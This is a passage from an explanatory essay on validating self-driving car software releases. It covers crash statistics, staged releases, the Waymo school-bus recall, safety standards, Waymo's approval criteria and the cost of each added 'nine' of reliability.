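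A doubling of injury crashes would almost certainly be detected, but a smaller increase could easily be missed. If the rate rose by a quarter, the count would reach the alarm level only about 24% of the time. The number of injury crashes is also an imperfect measure of serious ones. A release that handled fast cross-traffic badly might cause a few severe crashes while its improved parking prevented many minor ones, and the total would hardly change.

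The six-week figure is an assumption. A recall described below provides some real dates. It covers software from Waymo's driverless release of 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. Those two releases are 11 weeks apart, although there may have been others between them. At today's mileage, cars running one release for 11 weeks would drive about 42 million miles. Even if the rate of serious crashes doubled, the average number over that distance would still be less than one.

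### Replays and staged releases

Because crashes are too rare to guide individual releases, developers look for changes in behaviour. They can run the new software on recordings of earlier drives and compare its decisions with those of the old version. *Exiting the Simulation* (2022) recommends this kind of comparison, using a simulator to measure each version against the last and identify what an update has changed. Developers with millions of recorded fleet miles can check a new release against many situations before it reaches the road.

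Replay works well for perception, the part of the software that identifies what the sensors have picked up, because a cyclist in the recording is there whichever release processes it. Planning is harder to test with replay. If the new software brakes where the old software carried on, the rest of the recording shows the road from the wrong position, and the simulator has to predict how other road users would have reacted.

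Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that a simulator that developers have validated for one version of the driving software may be wrong about the next. Suppose a simulator has estimated the old release's crash rate almost perfectly, and the new release occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old release never made that manoeuvre, so the accurate estimate gives no assurance that the simulator correctly predicts how people will react to it.

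Developers also have to choose how much testing to repeat. *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020) raises the question of whether a change requires the whole validation process or only part of it, but does not answer it. Repeating only the tests closest to the change saves time but may miss a regression somewhere else. Even the full set of tests covers only situations that somebody has recorded or imagined.

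The next precaution is a staged release, in which a few cars run the new software before the rest. If 5% of Waymo's fleet drove with a new release for a week, it would cover about 190,000 miles. At the existing rate, the expected number of injury crashes over that distance is 0.13, and even a tenfold increase would raise it to only 1.3. Such a short trial could reveal a gross fault, but it could not show that the new release is as safe as the old one. A staged release also limits how many people a bad release can harm before the developer withdraws it. Engineers can also watch for more common events such as near misses, although Bishop and colleagues point out that how these relate to actual crashes is a major uncertainty.

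In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, argued that staged releases expose other road users to undue risk when the only reason for continuing is that nothing bad has happened yet. He proposed that developers instead build confidence from a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. His objection is persuasive when a developer has only a short, clean record, but weaker when the developer has strong independent evidence and uses the staged release as an additional check, since every release has to be used on public roads for the first time at some point.

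### The bootstrapping argument

Bishop and colleagues tried to calculate how much confidence a clean record justifies. "Bootstrapping" is their term for the common practice of using a small amount of driving to justify a larger amount, and so on. They calculate the chance that a fleet will have no mishap over a stated future distance, which is a more modest goal than Kalra and Paddock's goal of establishing the failure rate.

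The method is Bayesian, which means that it starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. Let P be the assessor's confidence, before any driving, that the car has no dangerous design fault. If the car has none, it will never cause a mishap of the kind they count, which excludes mechanical breakdowns and other drivers' recklessness. If it does have a fault, nobody knows how often the fault will cause a mishap, so the method assumes the worst. Let u be the chance that a faulty car would have completed the past driving without a mishap. After a clean record, the chance of driving k times as far again without a mishap is at least the lowest value, for any u between 0 and 1, of:

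(P + (1 − P) × uᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P) × u)

With P at 90% and k at 5, the lowest value is 94%, at a u of about 0.7. The worst case is therefore a fault that had a 70% chance of staying hidden over the distance driven so far but has only about a one-in-six chance of staying hidden over the next five times that distance. A more frequent fault would probably have appeared already, and a rarer one would be less likely to appear soon.

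The table gives the prior confidence an assessor needs in order to reach a chosen chance of driving on without a mishap.

| Future driving, as a multiple of past driving | For a 90% chance | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A clean record helps justify a similar amount of further driving. It adds almost nothing to the case for driving 100 times as far, because the assessor would need to be nearly as confident before seeing the record as after it. This is a numerical example of Littlewood and Strigini's point.

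A growing fleet also uses up its permitted distance faster. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, each year of clean operation justifies a further √(k + 1) − 1 years. That is about a year and a half when k is 5, compared with five years for a fleet of constant size. In an example for a small test programme, Bishop and colleagues assume 80% prior confidence and require a 90% chance of no accident, so k is 3. One car drives for the first month, three cars for the second and nine for the third. These 13 car-months justify another 39, so the nine cars can continue for a little over four months.

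The result depends on the prior confidence, which comes from design reviews, simulation and track tests. In a related calculation, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, found that Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles could fall to 69 million if the assessor was already 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than the target. Engineers have often been too confident. Bishop and colleagues cite the first control system for the Ariane 5 rocket, which had passed expensive checks but was certain to destroy the rocket. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls the analyses behind claims of very rare accidents "so often wrong".

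The method also assumes that future trips resemble past ones, so safe driving in summer is not evidence of safety in winter. A single mishap removes all confidence, so the method suits a new fleet's early months but not a large fleet that has occasional crashes, even if that fleet is acceptably safe. The method also requires that the car not change, and Bishop and colleagues accept that, for cars meant for general use on public roads, their model would hold only for the short periods between upgrades.

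They make an exception only if a developer can show convincingly that an update has not made the car less safe. The developer can then count the older version's miles as if the new version had driven them, and any error from doing so would make the new version look worse than it is. But a developer that could show the update was no less safe would already have solved most of the problem, and in practice it can only be fairly confident of this.

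*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much old evidence is worth when an assessor is only fairly confident that new conditions are no more dangerous. The paper observes that assessors usually count such evidence in full or discard it. In its example, a car has driven through 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The winter scenarios are then worth about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the assessor's doubt about summer. The example keeps the software fixed, and the paper leaves software updates to future work. Evidence from an old release might be worth more or less than this after an update, but the same limit would probably apply, because more driving with the old release cannot show whether the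 new one is as safe.

### Waymo and the school buses

Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a driverless Waymo car going around one. The car had passed close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

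Waymo first said that the car had approached from an angle where it could not see the lights or the stop sign, and that it had kept a safe distance from the children. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, the company said it had already made improvements and would make more in its next release.

More cases followed. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one in which a car drove past a bus while a pupil was still in the road. At least five came after Waymo told the district it had fixed the software, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school, from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News for *U.S. expands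 investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*.

On 10 December Waymo filed a recall, a formal correction of a safety defect, covering 3,067 vehicles. The correction was a software update that Waymo had finished installing on 17 November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a defect that could let a car stop for a school bus and then move off before the bus had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. According to the passage quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the defect arose because Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The software could classify a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and move the car on to clear the road.

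According to the recall, the defect began with the August release, which would make it a regression. But *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reported six cases in the city's schools since May, so some form of the problem may be older. Nobody reported an injury. Waymo's crash statistics were far better than those of human drivers throughout, but they could not have revealed the fault, and Waymo did not address it when it cited them in reply to questions about school buses.

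Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). He gave no rate in his statement for Waymo's vehicles or for human drivers. By 1 December the company had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, and the district said the 20th came after the update. More incidents occurred on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board is investigating them along with the earlier Austin cases.

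The later incidents may not all have the same cause. *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that in one January incident, a car that had stopped for a bus moved off after a remote worker wrongly told it that no children were present. If this account is right, an update could have corrected the original rule and still not prevented this violation. Waymo would also have had to change its procedures for remote staff.

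NHTSA opened a second inquiry on 6 November 2026, into the recall itself. It covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency opened it because "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to the filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has not published the total.

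Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reported that the company also said it would answer the agency's questions and welcomed discussion of how recall procedures should apply to automated-driving software that companies can keep updating.

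The fact that most violations came after the update shows that it did not eliminate the problem, but not that it had no effect. The update was finished only about three months after the August release, and the new inquiry came nearly a year later. Waymo's fleet was also growing. Even allowing for school holidays, the cars probably drove at least three times as far on school days after the update as before it. If the update had halved the rate of violations per mile, about 60% would still have happened afterwards. Publicity may also have led schools to report more of them.

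Waymo's figure has weaknesses too. The period without citations includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation. Waymo may also have corrected the fault with later updates, in which case the November remedy was inadequate even though the present software is sound. To tell these possibilities apart, investigators need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met under each release and how many they passed illegally. By the rule of three from the previous section, cars running a given release would have to meet about 3,000 stopped buses without a violation before investigators could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the release fails less than once in 1,000 encounters.

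## How does a developer decide that a release is ready?

Managers at Waymo approved the release with the school-bus fault before anyone knew about it. Crash statistics accumulate too slowly to guide such a decision, so a developer has to predict how a release will behave and then decide whether the residual risk (the risk that remains after the developer has reduced the known hazards) is acceptable.

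Industry standards and American law both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The Waymo paper *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes the standard definition of an unreasonable risk as one "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition doesn't set a number, so the developer has to. It first chooses an acceptance criterion, such as having no more injury crashes per mile than human drivers on the same streets. It then chooses a validation target, a result that would show the system meets the criterion. A target might be a predicted crash rate at least 20% below the human rate, with 95% confidence.

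### What the standards ask for

The oldest of the main standards, ISO 26262, deals with faults. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the series applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems in production vehicles. A typical case is a brake controller that stops working because a chip has failed. The requirements cover both the product and how the company develops it.

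A self-driving car can also be dangerous when nothing in it has broken. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that work as built but are inadequate. The designers may have failed to specify what the car should do in some situation, or its sensors and algorithms may not be good enough to do it. The school-bus fault seems to be an example, since the software was following a rule its designers had not written carefully enough.

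UL 4600 calls for a safety case, the structured argument described in the previous section. A developer might claim that its car yields to pedestrians at crossings, offer test results as evidence, and argue that the test conditions resemble those on the streets where the car will drive. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes the standard as non-prescriptive, so developers can choose their own technology and methods. The standard's scope statement describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

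The newest document, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, gives guidance on Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design to monitoring on the road. It includes a section on managing changes after release. It exempts any system already in operation or under development when it was published in April 2025, which seems to include Waymo's.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that developers need UL 4600 and ISO 5083 because the older ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5. But a developer that follows all four still has to set important numbers itself. For example, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that ISO 21448 has a formula for the length of a road test but no required level of confidence.

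### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo has published an unusually detailed account of how it approves a release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that the company's reviewers use. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before it expands into new areas, introduces a new vehicle or releases a safety-relevant software update, so someone at Waymo has to judge which updates are relevant to safety.

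| Group | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above a risk target |
| | Cybersecurity | How difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test for each of its requirements |
| Crashes | Collision avoidance | How the software handles simulated conflicts, compared with an attentive driver |
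| | Predicted collision risk | Expected crash rates, compared with human drivers and earlier releases |
| | High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause serious injury |
| Conduct | Impeded progress | How often the car stops, slows down or gets stranded where it shouldn't |
| | Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| | Vulnerable road users | How the car behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
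| Known problems | Conservative severity | The worst plausible outcome of each software bug |
| | Risk management | Risks that remain above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce them |
| | Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers on the road and respond, if necessary by suspending the service |

Several of these criteria assess the engineers' work rather than the car's driving. For system safety, reviewers check what share of the planned hazard analyses the engineers have completed and how thorough those analyses are. These checks can reveal a danger that nobody has investigated, but a complete set of analyses may still contain mistakes.

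Improving a car on one criterion can make it worse on another. A car that sits still too often does badly on impeded progress, and one way to fix this is to make the car more likely to move when it is blocking others. Waymo's cars started moving again at stopped school buses for almost exactly this reason. Reviewers can look at the success rate per encounter for selected behaviours under the rules-of-the-road criterion, but Favarò and colleagues don't say whether stopping for school buses is one of them.

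### How Waymo predicts crashes

In the collision-avoidance tests, engineers simulate dangerous situations that another road user has created, such as a driver running a red light, and compare the software's response with that of a reference model. Waymo's model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger. Engineers rate the software as better than, worse than or equal to the model in each scenario, based on whether there is a crash and how badly it would injure people. They grade similar scenarios as a group, and each group has its own pass mark.

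An attentive driver is a stricter standard than the average driver, but these tests cover only dangers that other people create. A car that caused conflicts by often braking for no reason could still pass the tests.

The predicted collision rate covers crashes of either kind. Waymo combines real collisions with simulations of what might have happened in near misses during testing and earlier operation. If a release has 40 near misses in two million miles, and simulation gives each a 5% chance of having become an injury crash, the predicted rate is one injury crash per million miles. By the earlier formula for estimating a rate, a count of 40 events is precise to within about 31%, whereas a count of two crashes would be almost useless. However, the gain in precision depends on the simulator being accurate. If the true chance was 10%, the real crash rate would be twice the prediction.

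Reviewers compare the predicted rates with those of human drivers at each level of severity, and with those of earlier releases. They also examine particular types of interaction. Some of the data may come from older releases that Waymo considers similar enough in behaviour, so the company must decide, as in the previous section, how far data from earlier releases applies to a changed system. Favarò and colleagues accept that such data may deserve a different degree of confidence, but give no rule for determining it.

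For the high-severity criterion, engineers list foreseeable scenarios that could seriously injure someone. They check how well their tests cover the list and how the software performs, both when it starts the conflict and when it responds to someone else's mistake. They can also track how often they discover a scenario that is not on the list. A falling rate of discovery suggests that few common scenarios are missing, but many rare ones may remain. A type of scenario that arises on average once in 50 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the 50 million miles that Waymo's fleet drives in a quarter. If there were 100 such types, about 37 would be missing from the list, and the fleet could expect about 37 encounters with them in the following quarter.

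### Who approves a release?

At Waymo, each criterion has a specialist who oversees the tests, proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and recommends a decision. The Safety Board then decides and is accountable for the result. The board also approves the targets, which Waymo sets or reconfirms before each round of evaluation. This should prevent reviewers from choosing targets after they have seen the test results.

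The board can approve a release with restrictions. It can exclude difficult conditions such as dense fog from the operating domain, cap the number of miles the fleet may drive, or allow more of those miles in one city than in another. It also decides how gradually to introduce the release.

Favarò and colleagues call Waymo's final step a "qualitative aggregation" of risk. In practice, senior people read the reports and form a view. No criterion formally outranks the others, and Waymo does not add the twelve results into one score. A single bad result seldom leads to rejection, although individual events have blocked deployments.

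Waymo formally escalates any risk that stays above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it. Someone must review and approve each "escalated issue", and engineers must resolve it by a deadline. This implies that a release can go out with known problems still open if reviewers have approved them.

Favarò and colleagues describe no similar procedure for disagreements between reviewers. Senior leaders can question the technical experts directly, and the owner of each criterion presents a report in person. But it's unclear from the published account whether a specialist on cyclists could appeal to the board if the committee recommended a release the specialist opposed, or whether the board would receive a written dissent. This matters when there is pressure to release features, because staff from Waymo's product and operations divisions take part at every level alongside those from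 safety, engineering and legal. The product and operations staff may know things about the service that safety specialists don't, but they also have more reason to want the release.

### A release that is worse near cyclists

An invented example shows how much the reviewers have to decide for themselves. Suppose engineers propose a release with the following predicted rates of injury crashes per million miles.

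| Type of injury crash | Human drivers | Current release | Proposed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a cyclist | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| All others | 3.55 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Total | 3.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The proposed release has 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers overall and 76% fewer with cyclists. It also has 14% fewer injury crashes overall than the current release, but its rate of crashes with cyclists is 50% higher, and the reviewers have to decide how much this matters.

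Reviewers might begin by asking whether an increase in failures is real. Suppose the collision-avoidance tests include 200 conflicts with cyclists. The current release did worse than an attentive driver in 10 of them, and the proposed release does worse in 16, with eight new failures and two old ones corrected. If each changed result had been equally likely to be better or worse, there would be about a 5% chance of a split at least as unfavourable as eight to two. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether this is a regression or noise.

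The pass mark may not show whether the proposed release is ready either. Both releases beat the attentive driver in 40 of the scenarios. If the score is wins minus losses, it falls from 30 to 24 with the proposed release, which passes if the mark is 20 and fails if it is 25. Whoever set the mark had to choose it without knowing that this case would arise.

If the increase is real, the reviewers have to compare different people's injuries. Over 50 million miles, the proposed release would cause about one more injury crash with a cyclist and six fewer of other kinds. A board would approve it if it counted every injury crash equally, but not if it thought a crash with a cyclist did more than six times as much harm as the average of the others. Some members might object to any such trade, because passengers have chosen to ride in the car but cyclists have not chosen to share the road with it.

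The board could compromise by keeping the current release in San Francisco and using the new one elsewhere. If San Francisco had 30% of the miles but 60% of the encounters with cyclists, this would avoid 60% of the additional cyclist crashes and give up about 30% of the other improvement. Or the board could wait six weeks for a correction. The fleet would drive about 23 million miles in that time, and staying with the current release would mean about two more injury crashes than switching at once. Delaying a release for safety reasons can therefore lead to injuries too, if the release really is safer on average.

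Under Waymo's process, the regression would probably also be escalated and given an owner and a deadline. This would keep people working on it, but the board would still have to decide whether to release the software now or wait.

### What outsiders cannot check

Favarò and colleagues leave out all of Waymo's numerical targets. In the high-severity criterion, they print ">X%" in place of the threshold. They argue that industry and regulators should agree on common minimum levels, but only after settling which measures to use. They refer readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its targets.

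That is a reasonable position on common standards, but it isn't a reason for Waymo to withhold the targets it already uses. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a release has to be 10% or 80% safer than human drivers, how confident Waymo must be of the difference, or how much worse a release may become for one group of road users. In the invented example, they wouldn't know the pass mark for cyclists or the release's score. They also can't see whether the board has lowered a target that an important release was about to miss.

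They can check the crash record afterwards. It is good evidence that Waymo's decisions have worked well overall, but it is little help in judging whether any particular approval was sound.

### Tests run by outsiders

Someone other than the developer can test the car instead. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that developers have disclosed little and mostly test out of public view. The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, designed a two-part assessment that treats the car as a black box, so testers need to know only how it drives, not how its software works.

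In the first part, testers put the car through set situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, and vary the difficulty. They used 11,701 recorded cut-ins to work out how hard human drivers brake. A case is high-risk if avoiding the crash takes harder braking than about 99% of those drivers used, and testers leave out cases that need harder braking than any of them managed. They run each case three times, and the car fails that competency if it collides even once.

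For the other part, the researchers simulate whole journeys in realistic traffic to estimate a crash rate. Crashes are too rare for this to work with ordinary simulated traffic, so they make the surrounding vehicles behave dangerously more often than real ones do. They correct for the exaggeration with importance sampling. If p is the probability of a sequence of events in real traffic and q is its probability in the simulation, each crash counts as p/q of a crash. For example, if a dangerous cut-in happens once in 100,000 encounters on the road and once in 100 in the simulation, each resulting crash counts as one thousandth of a crash. The estimate is correct on average if the model of real traffic is accurate, and it requires far fewer simulated miles.

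*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system. The system passed 6 of 14 competencies. It crashed in 79% of runs in which someone crossed the road away from a marked crossing, and in 71% of runs in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. In simulated traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with once every 333,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan, a gap of three nines per mile. The tests also showed that the software stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and its developers fixed this after the researchers told them.

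These results show that the assessment can identify a poor system and find faults its developers had missed, but not whether it could distinguish between two very good systems or detect a small regression between releases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. They also tested real cars on a track, but only to show that such tests were feasible, and the tests were too small to establish how well the assessment works on commercial systems. A Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving software passed both of the competencies they tested, and a Lincoln running Autoware showed room for improvement in avoiding risky situations.

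The pass rule also has weaknesses. In the test of unprotected left turns, with 91 cases and three runs of each, a car that crashed once in every 1,000 attempts would still pass about 76% of the time. Adding runs would catch such a car more often, but would also fail more systems that are acceptably safe. A car can also pass by being timid. Autoware overreacted in most of the cut-in cases it passed, and Waymo's impeded-progress criterion exists partly to catch that kind of driving. The 14 competencies correspond to crash types that made up 63% of crashes in the surrounding county, and the assessment covers only daytime driving in good weather on roads with a 30 mph limit.

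Testers also need access to the software. Anyone can run Autoware in a simulator because its code is public, but a company with private software would have to let the testers use it. Otherwise, they could only test the cars on a track, which is too slow for estimating a crash rate.

### Can residual risk be estimated with less driving?

Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt, funded by the car-parts supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to estimate residual risk with less road testing. They began with ISO 21448's formula for how far a system must drive without a failure, which is the calculation behind the rule of three.

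The easiest way to shorten the test is to accept a lower confidence level. An example in the standard uses 67%, and raising this to 99% would make the test about 4.2 times as long (the paper gives 4.6). Betschinske and colleagues warn that lowering the confidence level without a good reason could look like negligence.

A better approach is to count something that happens more often than a crash. Emergency braking systems sometimes brake when there is nothing ahead, which causes a collision only if another vehicle is following closely and fails to stop. Suppose a vehicle is close behind in one in ten cases, and hits the braking car in one in five of those. The acceptable rate of false braking is then 50 times the acceptable rate of collisions, so the test can be 50 times shorter. The shorter test is unreliable if the two proportions are wrong, and a new system may change them by driving at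 different times or in denser traffic.

Developers can also reduce the mileage they need by studying near misses. Statisticians can fit a curve to a car's closest encounters and extend it to estimate how often the distance will reach zero, meaning a crash. In some of the studies that Betschinske and colleagues reviewed, this method produced crash rates consistent with traffic statistics from much less driving than a conventional test requires. But the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness, and there is no agreed method for choosing the measure.

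Simulated scenarios are cheaper still, but their results can't be converted directly into a crash rate on the road. Testers would need to know how often each scenario occurs and whether they had missed any important ones. They also have to assume that a car behaves similarly in similar scenarios, for example that a car that copes with a cyclist at 20 and 24 miles an hour will also cope at 22. Betschinske and colleagues cite work showing that such assumptions don't always hold. Developers can also replay old recordings, but a car with new sensors would have recorded the same road differently. Waymo faces this problem whenever it introduces a new vehicle.

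The review concludes that none of the ten approaches can fully replace road testing. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings behind this conclusion are subjective, and their worked example is emergency braking, not a robotaxi. Their findings still support Waymo's decision to combine several methods, because each fails in a different way. However, a mistake in the simulator could affect several of Waymo's criteria at once, so twelve favourable results are weaker evidence than twelve independent ones would be.

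### Should developers judge themselves?

The main criticism of Waymo's process is that the company proposes the targets, runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. People who write a safety case for their own product may look harder for evidence in its favour. Favarò and colleagues recognised this concern in 2023, citing the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Waymo gave the job of writing its safety case to a team separate from the people who run the tests, and added an internal reviewer to look for bias. These measures protect against honest mistakes, but they are weaker against commercial pressure because the separate team and the reviewer work for the same company and depend on its success.

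Waymo replies that no single metric or method can establish that a car is safe, which is largely correct. An average crash rate can hide a fault in how the car behaves near school buses, and a set of test scenarios can miss dangers nobody has thought of. If a regulator required one crash rate from every company, developers might also be pushed to improve that number at the expense of everything else.

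But the reply doesn't answer the criticism. An outside assessor could examine all twelve criteria, including the targets and the reports on each release, without reducing them to one number. Waymo could disclose them in confidence if it feared competitors would copy its methods. UL 4600 already provides for independent assessment as well as self-assessment, although in 2021 Waymo proposed that American regulation begin with companies certifying their own safety cases. An outside assessor would face the same hard judgements about cyclists and pass marks as Waymo's board, but would have no feature of its own to release.

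## How much more work does each gain in reliability take?

If a release misses its reliability target, the developer's managers need to know how long it will take to lower the failure rate enough to meet it. People in and around the industry disagree enormously about this, with some estimating that a developer that has reached three nines has done half the work of reaching six, and others that it has done only a thousandth. No developer appears to have published figures comparing engineering hours or spending with measured failure rates, so all these estimates are impressions. Data on testing and machine learning do give some idea of which are plausible.

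### What people in the industry have said

The best-known estimate comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*), and a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He thought Tesla had gone through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his roughly five years there, or 20 to 30 months per nine. He didn't say what unit he was using or what counted as a failure, so nobody can check the estimate against Tesla's records.

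Karpathy was explaining why a good demonstration can come long before a product. Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986. In about 2014, an early Waymo car took him on a perfect drive around Palo Alto, and he thought the technology was very close. One drive is weak evidence of reliability, because even a poor car will usually complete it. A car that fails every 100 miles has a 90% chance of finishing a ten-mile drive without a failure, compared with 99.999% for a car that fails every million miles. A passenger would probably not notice the difference, even though the second car is four nines more reliable.

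Sacha Arnoud, then a director of engineering at Waymo, made a similar point in a 2018 lecture at MIT, transcribed as *Sacha Arnoud, Director of Engineering, Waymo*. "When you're 90% done, you still have 90% to go," he said, because 90% of the technology takes only 10% of the time. The last 10% would therefore take nine times as long as everything before it. He also listed things that had to grow tenfold, including the size of the team, the capabilities of the sensors and the quality of the testing. He gave no figure for total effort, although Insurance Thought Leadership's *Driverless Cars and the '90-90 Rule'* reported him as saying that the last 10% was taking ten times the initial effort. If a team ten times as large worked for nine times as long, the effort would be 90 times as great.

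Waymo's history roughly fits Arnoud's claim about time. Google started the project in 2009, and by the end of 2010 its cars had completed ten 100-mile routes that the team had chosen in advance. Waymo first took the safety driver out in late 2017, so completing those routes took at most about a fifth of the time needed to reach that point. But we can't use Arnoud's remark to calculate how much work each extra nine of reliability takes, because "90% of the technology" isn't a measure of reliability.

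The writer Kevin Kelly is more pessimistic than Karpathy. In *The March of Nines*, published on The Technium, he calls the idea that every nine takes the same effort "workplace folklore" and reports that some technologists think each takes ten times the effort of the last. Each step would then need more resources than all the earlier ones combined. He estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion so far, and believes it will need at least another decade and another $25 billion before one person can look after 100,000 cars.

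Waymo's cars drive about 99.9999% of miles without an injury crash, which is six nines of reliability. If each nine had cost the same, each would have cost about $4 billion, and another $25 billion would add six more. Kelly's forecast makes sense only if Waymo needs that many more, or if the next nine costs far more than the average of the earlier ones. He offers no evidence for either, and presents the figure as his own belief.

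In January 2026, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that Tesla's goal of "safe unsupervised self-driving" would take about 10 billion miles of training data. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) quotes the post, in which he blamed reality's "super long tail of complexity". According to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*, he was replying to someone who had written about the gap between demonstrations and products. Tesla's customers had driven nearly 6 billion miles with its driver-assistance system by the end of September 2025.

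Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) criticised Musk's new figure of 10 billion miles as a change of target after another missed deadline, and Electrek later reported that he had previously indicated 6 billion would be enough. The supervised fleet passed 10 billion miles in 2026 without Tesla switching customers' cars to unsupervised driving. This is consistent with Musk's wording, because he said the miles were needed, not that they would be enough. His figure is only coincidentally close to Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion miles, which is the distance a fleet would have to drive to prove that its death rate was 20% below the human rate. Miles driven with a human supervising cannot prove that about a driverless system.

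### From three nines to six

Suppose a developer has reached three nines of reliability (99.9%) and wants six (99.9999%), which means cutting the failure rate by a factor of 1,000. The table compares three assumptions about how much work each additional nine takes.

| Each nine costs | Cost of the next three nines, as a multiple of all spending so far | Share of that cost spent on the sixth nine |
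|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 1 | 33% |
| As much as all earlier nines together | 7 | 57% |
| Ten times the last | 1,000 | 90% |

If the first three nines took five years, the next three would take five, 35 or 5,000 years with the same staff. In terms of the failure rate F, the total work W on the first assumption is:

W = c × log₁₀(1/F)

Here c is the work needed for one nine. If each nine doubles the total work W, then W grows in proportion to (1/F)^0.30, where F is the failure rate. If each nine takes ten times as much work as the last, W grows almost in proportion to 1/F, so halving the failure rate roughly doubles the total work.

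A company's total spending can't show which assumption is right. If Waymo has spent $25 billion to reach six nines, the first three cost $12.5 billion if every nine cost the same, about $3 billion if each nine after the first doubled the total, and about $25 million if each nine cost ten times the last. Comparing the company's spending each year with its rate of one fixed type of failure that year would distinguish between these possibilities.

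Even Karpathy's estimate implies diminishing returns. A fleet that drives 100 million miles and fails once every 1,000 miles will have 100,000 failures. The next nine of reliability prevents 90,000 of them, the second prevents 9,000, and the third prevents 900. If all three take the same amount of work, the work needed to prevent one failure rises tenfold with each nine.

### Reliability growth

Engineers model how a product's reliability improves as they test and repair it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains how this applies to software. Each fault has some chance of causing a failure during use. When a failure occurs, engineers try to repair the fault behind it, then resume testing until another fault causes a failure.

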